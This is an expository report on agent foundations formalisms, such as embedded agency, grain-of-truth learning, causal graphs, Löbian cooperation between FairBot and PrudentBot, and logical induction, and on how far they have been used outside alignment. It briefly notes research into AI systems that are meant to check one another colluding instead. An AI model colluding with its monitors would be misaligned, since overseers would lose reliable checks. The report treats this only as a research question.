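# Agent foundations formalisms used outside their original alignment purpose: the track record

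## What agent foundations is for, and what counts as use outside it

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents, which are systems that hold beliefs, weigh options and act toward a goal. Researchers began it to support the alignment of advanced AI, which means getting a capable machine to pursue what its builders intend. It mostly produces formalisms, which are sets of definitions with theorems about them, and few of these describe any existing machine. Some of this mathematics has since appeared in other fields, including game theory, logic, causal inference, fairness research and learning theory. What those fields gained from it is a separate question from what the gain proves about agent foundations.

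### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is a well-known statement of the field's problems. It contrasts two characters, one of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Economists and computer scientists mostly theorize about agents like Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that assigns probabilities to all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it is more powerful than any environment it reasons about.

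Emmy, the other character, plays real life, and she is part of the world she acts on. She is therefore smaller than that world and cannot store even one complete description of it. Bayesian reasoning starts with many complete descriptions and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, so Emmy cannot take even the first step.

She also has to reason about herself. Suppose she must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. The usual way to value the five is to compute her expected utility conditional on taking it, which requires dividing by the probability that she takes it. That probability is zero. Other agents complicate her reasoning further, since some may predict her or run the same program as she does.

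Logic poses another problem. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian who knows the axioms of arithmetic already knows every theorem. Emmy, by contrast, might know the laws of physics exactly and still be unsure what follows from them. This is hard to fix because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. *Embedded Agency* warns that if Emmy starts from a computable but inconsistent distribution and updates it on each theorem as she proves it, her beliefs swing about and never settle. The survey then covers two further problems: how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

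Demski and Garrabrant argue that today's basic concepts of agency transfer poorly to agents like Emmy, and that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts will be in a bad position. They don't predict that a future machine will fail because it chooses badly between banknotes. They compare the work to science rather than engineering, and describe their framing as more curiosity-driven than that of an earlier research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, which presented much the same problems as worth understanding for alignment. This makes the purpose of the whole field rather broad, since research into agency in general can be expected to interest game theorists too. For a track record, it is safer to define each formalism's purpose as the use its authors stated when they first published it.

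### Realizability, and how it fails between learners

Much of learning theory assumes realizability, meaning the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers and has a prior probability above zero.

Some guarantees survive without it. Let the learner give hypothesis *h* the prior weight w(*h*), and let M be the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. For any data *x*, M(*x*) is at least w(*h*) · *h*(*x*), because the other terms in the average can't be negative. Taking logarithms,

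−log M(*x*) ≤ −log *h*(*x*) − log w(*h*).

The left side is the learner's total prediction loss, which exceeds the loss of *h* by at most a constant, no matter how much data there is. If *h* has prior weight 1/1024, that constant is 10 bits. The bound holds even if *h* is false, but anyone who wants more than accurate prediction still has to assume realizability. According to *Embedded Agency*, without that assumption the learner's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and its estimates of averages or causal structure may be badly off.

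Realizability is at worst unrealistic for a single learner, but it can be contradictory for two learners in a game. Game theorists call the corresponding assumption a "grain of truth", after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. It requires each player to give positive prior probability to what the others will in fact do. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if players who repeat a known game meet this condition, and each plays a best response to his beliefs, they converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The condition is hard to satisfy because it needs a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

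*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever. Each player considers a class of possible strategies for the other. For every time *t*, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until time *t* or until the opponent defects, and then always defects. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. A player who expects an opponent from this class does best to cooperate until he thinks the opponent is about to defect, and then to defect for good. That plan is also in the class, so each player's beliefs can include the strategy the other actually uses.

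Leike and colleagues note that the property breaks if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against a possible tit-for-tat player, the best response can be to return to cooperation after a period of defection, and no strategy in the class does that. Adding the strategies that do changes the best responses again. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. Using the class of all strategies doesn't help either. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) observe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, that class is uncountable in any nontrivial infinite game, and usually nobody can define a useful prior over it.

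Simulation also fails when both players are known programs and each tries to run the other's program and respond to whatever it does. Player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end, so neither ever acts.

Economists met this difficulty well before agent foundations researchers did. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) showed that in some games where players are unsure of one another's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. A rational player acts on his prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change his behavior, and the change makes the prediction wrong. The 1999 version of the paper adds that in almost every period, at least one player gives a real chance to an action that the opponent is certain not to take.

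### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows represent direct causal influence between variables. Judea Pearl and others developed the modern theory from the 1980s on, for purposes unrelated to alignment. The joint distribution must factor into a product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. D-separation is a graphical rule for finding the conditional independences that this factorization implies.

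Learning about a common effect can make two independent causes dependent, as an example with three variables shows. Let X and Y be tosses of two fair coins, and let Z be a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. The graph is X → Z ← Y. The coins are independent, so the chance that X is heads is 1/2 whatever Y shows. If the bell rings, three of the four equally likely outcomes remain, and X is heads in two of them, so the chance rises to 2/3. If Y then turns out to be tails, X must be heads, but if Y is heads, the chance for X falls back to 1/2.

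A chain behaves the opposite way. Suppose someone records the result of coin X in a note Z, with occasional errors, and a clerk copies the note into a ledger Y, also with errors. The graph is X → Z → Y. The coin and the ledger are correlated, but someone who has read the note can't predict the ledger any better by also learning the coin's result. The same holds for a common cause, X ← Z → Y.

In a graph of any size, a path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set S of variables with known values blocks a path if the path passes through a member of S at which the arrows do not collide. S also blocks a path that contains a collision, as at the bell, if neither the variable where the arrows meet nor anything downstream of it is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that fits the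 graph.

Inferring the graph from data is harder. The chain, the reversed chain and the common cause all force the same independence, so they can't be distinguished by independence alone. Particular probabilities can also produce independences that the graph doesn't force. If the bell rings when the two coins match, X is a direct cause of Z, yet the chance of a ring is 1/2 whether X is heads or tails. Most methods for recovering causal graphs assume that such coincidences don't occur.

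### The 2025 dispute, and why use elsewhere is evidence

In *Agent foundations*, an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Altair tried to describe what kind of research this is. He studies a phenomenon in the real world, as scientists do, but almost entirely through mathematics. He wrote that he had at no point thought "what I need now is to run an experiment". Powerful agents don't exist yet, and in his view current AI models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. The field has the facts it needs but lacks an understanding of them. He compared the field to computability theory, which people with the right concepts could have worked out in Charles Babbage's day without knowing anything about transistors.

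The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. They argued that experiments are how one finds out whether a framework maps onto anything real. Researchers can already study humans and current AI models, they said, and there is little reason to trust a theory of agency on future machines if it doesn't apply to either. They also objected to theorists taking reassurance from history, because people hear only about the pure mathematics that later proved useful, which is a small share of the total. They added that computation may have been unusually easy to formalize. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and said it had persistently failed to connect its idealized models to real systems.

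Altair replied that avoiding experiments is different from avoiding reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions fit the world, and he means to apply the theory once he has one, but after a little over three years he did not have one. The commenter aysja cited Einstein's thought experiments, Maxwell's demon and Turing machines as foundational ideas that came from thinking first, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that the method is supposed to discard experiments, whereas a theorem with no contact with observation never gets discarded. Cole Wyeth cited a successful prediction that language models would, without extra training, do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution, an idealized prior over all computable patterns. He called the link "very loose".

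The critic has the stronger argument on the narrow question. The defenders mostly promise that the research will connect to real systems later, and the one example they gave is weak by its author's own account. That doesn't show that the research will fail, but anyone who wants to judge it now needs some other check.

Use in another field could be evidence that a definition captures something real. A definition may appeal to the people who wrote it because it suits their tastes and their way of posing the problem. If a stranger finds it useful for an unrelated problem, taste is a poor explanation, and the definition is more likely to describe a structure that exists independently of their interests. An outside problem also supplies part of what the critic found missing, because a formalism can fail to solve it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely the use is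 if the concept captures something real than if it doesn't. Citations between friends are weak evidence because they are likely in either case. Even strong evidence of this kind has a limit, since a formalism that settles a question in game theory may still be useless for aligning a machine.

*Agent foundations* says that Alan Turing worked out computability to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One of them, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his machines to settle a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide every statement of logic. The title of Turing's 1936 paper names that problem. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. If dsj is right, Turing's work is a weaker precedent for deliberately developing theory ahead of a technology, but a better example of a formalism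 used outside its original purpose. It is also the kind of famous success that the critic said people over-count.

### Four questions and five grades of uptake

Outside use, then, means use of a formalism on a problem that is not about aligning AI. To weigh an instance of it, it helps to ask:

1. Was the use foreseen? If the authors announced it in their first paper, it shows good planning and no surprise.
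2. Are the users independent, that is, neither authors of the formalism nor close collaborators of theirs?
3. Does the formalism do work that older tools could not? A new notation for an old theorem is a convenience.
4. Had people outside the field already posed the problem? If not, the field may be answering its own question under another field's name.

These four questions are original to this report, and a different set might produce a different ranking of the cases. From here on, a formalism counts as a case of unplanned fruitfulness only if it solves or reshapes a problem outside agent foundations that its authors did not have in mind.

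Uptake also varies in depth, and it is easy to mistake the shallow kinds for the deep ones:

- **Citation.** A paper lists the work, perhaps in a sentence on related research, and would read the same without it.
- **Borrowed vocabulary.** Writers adopt a term or a picture and leave the theorems behind.
- **Application by the original authors.** They carry their own formalism to a new problem. The mathematics may be excellent, but nobody else has yet found it worth the trouble of learning.
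- **Extension by independent users.** Other people prove new theorems with the definitions, or alter the definitions to suit their needs.
- **Solution of an outside problem.** Work with the formalism settles something that people elsewhere wanted settled.

The grades are not a strict ranking. Authors can solve an outside problem with their own formalism, which is good evidence that the mathematics is useful but little evidence that others have adopted it. Independent users can also extend a formalism for years without answering any question outsiders had asked.

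### How the cases were chosen

This report covers formalisms that have published definitions and theorems for which someone has claimed a later use. Six qualify: cooperation between programs using Löb's theorem, logical induction, reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism, causal influence diagrams and finite factored sets.

This way of choosing favors success. It excludes formalisms for which nobody claims a second use, so the six cannot yield a success rate for the field, and the anonymous critic's objection about forgotten mathematics applies fully to them. The six are better suited to showing how far the most promising examples got. The claims also tend to come from people close to the work, who are the most likely both to notice a use and to overrate it.

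There is also some bias in the other direction. Requiring theorems excludes informal ideas, which may account for some of the field's widest influence. Most of the six formalisms are also young. Reflective oracles date from 2015 and logical induction from 2016, so a lack of outside use by now is weaker evidence against them than it would be against mathematics from Turing's time.

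## Programs that cooperate by proof: Löb's theorem in open-source game theory

The earliest of the six formalisms concerns players that are computer programs able to read each other's source code. Its main result is that two such programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even if they aren't copies of each other, with neither risking being cheated. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Researchers now call the wider subject open-source game theory.

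### Copies that recognize each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own score by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so both defect and get 1 point each.

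*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one attempt to escape this result to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each is really choosing between 2 points and 1. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Most decision theorists doubt that similar minds are enough to guarantee the same choice.

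The argument is easier to assess if the players are programs. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore proposed modelling them as Turing machines that exchange their code before the game, although he still thought cooperation irrational. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A program can run this test because it can use quining, a standard trick, to reconstruct its own source code. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

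Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs that can read one another's source code. Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium. They cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits any other program instead, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

A small literature followed in economics and computer science. Lance Fortnow proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, which describes the range of outcomes they can sustain. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, two of whom had introduced the grain of truth condition, also proved one. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes published a related theory of contracts that refer to one another in *Econometrica* in 2012. None of this work used Löb's theorem.

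CliqueBot checks the text of its opponent's program and ignores what the program does, so two copies defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one or rewrites it in another programming language. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but a human would then have to work out which programs belong on it. Simulating the opponent instead leads to the endless regress described in the previous section.

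### Löb's theorem

FairBot, the central program in Barasz and colleagues' paper, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

For any sentence φ, let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that a PA proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is then:

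If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" (□φ → φ) only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway, even though we believe that whatever PA proves is true. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis. If PA could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, then PA could prove the hypothesis itself, which would be alarming if the hypothesis were false. When φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the consistency of PA, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

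The proof needs three facts about □. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA can prove that provability carries over from an implication and its premise to the conclusion. And PA proves □φ → □□φ for every φ. With these, the argument takes six steps:

1. By a standard technique for self-reference, choose a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. PA can reason about its own proof of the left-to-right direction, so it proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
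3. Since □ψ implies □□ψ, this simplifies to □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption □φ → φ, so PA proves □ψ → φ.
5. The sentence in step 4 is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and hence also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and step 4, PA proves φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots seem unable to cooperate with each other, since each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch reports that he posed a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

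Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". PA can read off from the two programs that

□B → A and □A → B.

Suppose A ∧ B is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by the two implications both A and B are true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

This is the condition in Löb's theorem with A ∧ B in place of φ. PA therefore proves A ∧ B, both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

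The argument still works if the two programs are written in different programming languages or encode proofs as numbers in different ways. They can even use formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems contain a common part strong enough for the argument. FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, and what PA proves is true.

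The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, the same argument with the actions exchanged shows that two copies of it defect against each other. Löb's theorem implies that both copies take whichever action requires a proof, so it leads FairBots to cooperate only because their designers chose cooperation as that action.

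### PrudentBot and a mixed pairing

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 points when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving consideration, so cooperating with it isn't necessarily decent. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate and put you in hospital but never does. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, but nobody thinks you should infect your friends in return.

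They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if it can prove two things:

- in PA, that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- in PA+1, that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's second search needs this axiom, as its pairing with FairBot shows. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects requires proving that PA contains no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". PA can refute that sentence, so a proof of it would make PA inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists is therefore the same as showing that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do immediately but PA cannot do.

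FairBot thus passes the second test, and PA can verify this because it can check any particular finite proof, including one that uses the extra axiom. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to cooperating if PA proves that FairBot cooperates. That gives the same pair of implications as before, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PrudentBot passes its own second test for a similar reason, and two PrudentBots also cooperate. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

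With the payoffs used here, each program on the left gets the following:

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No program in the table does better than PrudentBot against any of the four opponents, but Barasz and colleagues show that it isn't optimal in general. Their counterexample, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. An opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program, so no program is best against all opponents. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had proved similar impossibility results for games between Turing machines in the early 1990s.

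Checking how an opponent treats DefectBot is also necessary, because a program can only tell FairBot from CooperateBot by looking at how they treat a third party. Suppose a program uses only proofs about how its opponent treats it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates in return, and PA can prove that too. FairBot then passes the same tests as CooperateBot, so the program has to cooperate with both.

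FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, programs whose actions depend only on which statements about their opponent's behavior are provable. Logicians had already shown that self-referential definitions of this kind have exactly one solution, so any two modal agents have a definite outcome, and two of the group wrote software that computes it. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had earlier studied strategies that respond directly to each other's output. Their method often doesn't settle what the programs will do, because it yields several consistent outcomes or none.

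### From a decision theory puzzle to programs that halt

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues developed the rest in April 2013 at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on AI alignment. They thank readers of LessWrong for comments on a preprint.

They were interested in decision theory, particularly Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted your choice and arranged your rewards accordingly. Critch explains the connection with two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their decisions at the same moment, so neither printout has a causal effect on the other. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its causal consequences, therefore favors printing "defect". But a program that printed "defect" would be a different program, and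 its opponent would have found no proof of cooperation. FairBot can't get the 3 points for defecting alone against another FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

None of these programs could run on a real computer, because their searches may never end. Barasz and colleagues expected versions with bounded proof lengths to behave the same way. They also called the reliable exchange of source code artificial and warned that applying the results to governments or companies would not be straightforward.

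Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, set out to prove this for a program he called FairBot*ₖ*, which considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. He needed a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Write □*ₙ*φ for the statement that φ has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Critch's preprint of 2016 states roughly the following:

Suppose a proof system proves that, for all *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof in the system of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true (□*f*(*k*) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*)). If *f* grows fast enough, then for some threshold the system proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above it.

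For FairBot, *f*(*k*) is *k*, and *p*(*k*) is the statement that FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with itself. The proof follows the same six steps as before, but now the length of each step matters. The argument for a particular *k* has to include *k* itself, which takes about log₂ *k* binary digits, or 333 for *k* = 10¹⁰⁰. The step from □ψ to □□ψ adds more length, because the system must prove that it has a proof. Critch estimated that a well-designed system could do this in a length proportional to that of the original proof. The total length would then grow like log *k*, while the budget grows like *k*, so the proof fits when *k* is large enough.

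He extended the result to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof, within a set budget, that the other will cooperate. Each budget also allows for the length of the opponent's code, and the two budgets can differ. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his paper in 2019.

### The gap in the bounded theorem

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded Löb theorem while checking a problem about the theorem, and proposed a repair. According to the survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), the problem was part of about 200 pages of open problems that Lionel Levine had generated overnight with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and then asked Sol to check. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on July 28.

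Levine's list of remaining work includes "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". This suggests that the problem was the requirement that *f* grow fast enough. The 2016 preprint requires only that *f* actually grow that fast, but the argument takes place inside the proof system, so the system must be able to prove this.

A short example shows that the difference matters. Let S be a consistent proof system that contains PA. Define *f*(*k*) to be 0 if some number up to *k* encodes a proof of a contradiction in S, and *k* otherwise. Since S is consistent, *f*(*k*) always equals *k*, but S can't prove that. Now let *p*(*k*) be the statement that no number up to *k* encodes such a proof. S can prove that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true, because either *p*(*k*) is true or *f*(*k*) is 0 and no proof is that short. By the theorem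 as the preprint states it, S would then prove *p*(*k*) for all large *k*, and so prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This example doesn't affect FairBot, because its budget is *k*, which involves no hidden condition. Still, someone had to check the growth requirement for an actual proof system. The threshold raises a related worry, because PA has nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. If PA proved only that some threshold exists, the threshold in such a model might be one of these extra numbers, and no computer can run a search that long.

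In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since dealt with both points for one concrete system. They had already proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program checks mechanically. According to Levine, that version used a special-purpose proof calculus. Their newer system is PA plus two symbols for the two actions and an axiom about them. Instead of assuming how efficiently the system can verify its own proofs, they prove a bound on the work required, a polynomial of degree 16. The threshold in their theorem is an ordinary natural number.

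Nobody has calculated a useful value for the budget *k* that the programs need in order to cooperate. If the argument took (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ symbols, *k* would not be large enough to fit it until about 3 × 10³², which is far beyond any computer. The true length may be much shorter, since a bound that is sufficient for a proof is often very loose. Levine poses this as an open problem: given a proof of *k* symbols that a sentence satisfies the condition in Löb's theorem, how many symbols does the shortest proof of the sentence need? He suggests starting with two specific programs and tabulating the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

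### What the Lean proofs settled

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* reports a first library of machine-checked results for nine programs. People hand-wrote proofs of the outcomes of all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. An automated pipeline of AI agents then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. The paper's stated aim is robust cooperation in multi-agent systems.

The library of Duclaux and colleagues is much larger, at about 159,000 lines. They designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves, while Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines are needed to prove one fact, that the system can verify its own proofs with bounded resources. The Lean checker verifies every proof, so readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to judge whether ten of the definitions describe the intended game.

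Their best-known result concerns two programs from a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it is FairBot with a limited proof search. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. That paper had left open what happens when the two play each other.

Duclaux and colleagues noticed that the programs are mirror images, since exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot gives CupodBot. The same exchange turns any proof in their system into another valid proof of equal length, because the axioms of arithmetic don't mention the actions and the one axiom that does is symmetric. Every search by one program therefore succeeds exactly when the mirrored search succeeds, so mirrored programs facing each other must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates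 with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

This argument is elegant and doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it depends on how Duclaux and colleagues set up the system. They stated the action axiom in both orders and counted every symbol equally to make the symmetry exact.

Löb's theorem plays a larger role in a correction that Critch, Dennis and Russell made to the same 2022 paper. It concerns a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. The paper had given an example in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Let *p* be "DIMCID defects" and *q* be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not *p*, then *q*", which is equivalent to "*p* or *q*". A proof of *p* would also prove "*p* or *q*", and DIMCID would find it and defect. So if *p* is provable, *p* is true,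 and Löb's theorem then implies that *p* is provable when the proof-search budget is large enough. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

PrudentBot was harder to bound than FairBot. Its second test looks for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and an opponent like FairBot defects there only because its own proof search fails. Proving that a search fails can require a longer proof than the search allows. Consider a program that searches for a proof, within *k* symbols, that it defects against itself, and cooperates if it finds one. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, making the proven statement false. The search therefore fails and the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits within *k* symbols.

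The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using the stronger system PA+1. In Duclaux and colleagues' library, all programs share one system, and PrudentBot uses the same budget for both tests. No one knows whether this version cooperates with a copy of itself. If it does, the system can prove in about *n* symbols that it contains no contradiction shorter than about *n* symbols. Friedman and Pudlák showed only that such a proof needs at least *n*^ε symbols for some positive ε. Barasz and colleagues had expected bounded versions of all their theorems to hold with the right parameters, but that remains open for this version of PrudentBot.

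### Cooperation without logic

Programs can also cooperate robustly by simulating each other, if they use a little randomness. In Levine's description, each program acts immediately with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the result. Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust program equilibrium" (2019) is an early paper on this approach.

Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the action it chooses. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. With ε = 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate.

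An opponent gains little by switching. If he submits a program that defects with probability *q*, he gains *q* points from his own defections. His opponent copies a defection with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and each such defection costs him 2 points. His expected score is

2 + *q* − 2(1 − ε)*q* = 2 − (1 − 2ε)*q*,

which is below 2 for any positive *q* as long as ε is less than one half. DefectBot, for example, gets 1.1 points when ε = 0.05. The simulating program is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot one time in twenty. FairBot never does this. On the other hand, the simulating program needs no proof system and can run on an ordinary computer.

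In a 2025 paper, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterized the equilibria that such strategies can reach. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the Löbian method and less "mind-bending". This research uses the setting that Howard and Tennenholtz created and doesn't build on Löb's theorem. It is evidence for the appeal of program games, but only indirectly for the appeal of what agent foundations contributed to them.

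Logical induction and reflective oracles, two other formalisms from agent foundations, address the same difficulty. Levine suggests that logical induction could assign probabilities to an opponent's behavior when no proof is available yet. Reflective oracles randomize some answers, which stops the regress of programs predicting each other's predictions.

### How the case does on the four questions

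Game theory was close to the whole purpose of this work, so using it there is hardly an outside use. Barasz and colleagues present their result as a contribution to game theory and decision theory, and they don't discuss AI alignment. Critch writes in his preprint that he hopes it will interest "game theorists and logicians alike", and he gives the safe deployment of advanced AI as a reason for the research.

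The record on independent users is mixed, because new people have extended the work but they already shared the field's concerns. Critch worked at the institute that hosted the workshop, and he credits Paul Christiano, one of the 2014 authors, with persuading him that a bounded theorem should exist. Duclaux and colleagues, a separate group based mainly in Zürich, have extended the theory considerably, but their motive is alignment. They want to know when AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. Levine is recruiting mathematicians for AI safety.

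This case is fairly strong evidence that the formalism can do things older tools could not. Game theorists could already get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a program equilibrium, so Löb's theorem added no new outcomes. It let programs cooperate without identical source code while remaining unexploitable, and it gave a unique answer where van der Hoek and colleagues' method sometimes gave several. Simulation later achieved much of the same robustness with less computation, which makes the Löbian method less necessary than it seemed in 2014. The Löbian method is still the better choice when a program must never cooperate with a defector.

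People outside the field had clearly posed the original problem. Rapoport's question about rational cooperation goes back to the 1960s, and Binmore and Howard had put it in terms of programs by the late 1980s. DupocBot and CupodBot come from Critch, Dennis and Russell, so when Duclaux and colleagues worked out the result of a match between them, they answered a question that came from within open-source game theory. The question about short consistency proofs comes from logicians, but so far the study of PrudentBot has encountered it without resolving it.

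Agent foundations researchers used their own formalism to make progress on an outside problem, and independent users with an alignment motive then extended it. This is a respectable but unsurprising record. The main ideas also came mostly from other fields into agent foundations. Its researchers were the first to combine Löb's theorem, provability logic and program equilibrium, but all three already existed.

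## Logical induction and its reception among logicians and philosophers

FairBot acts only on proofs, but people hold many mathematical beliefs without proof. Many mathematicians are fairly confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Qiaochu Yuan observed in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) that most of us would give odds of about one in ten on any particular value for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. We are uncertain because we can't compute the digit, not because it is random.

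Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities well to logical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a single criterion, an algorithm that meets it, and many theorems that follow from it. All five researchers worked at MIRI, including Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Philosophers had been working on the problem for decades, so there was already an outside audience for the theory.

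### Logical omniscience and three earlier answers

An ideal Bayesian, unlike Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, already knows every theorem, because standard probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply that it is, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of this as that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem, called logical omniscience, by 1950.

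Yuan explains it in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which a set of axioms holds. Coherent probabilities amount to a random choice among the models. They can represent doubt about statements that the axioms leave undecided, but not about theorems, which hold in every model.

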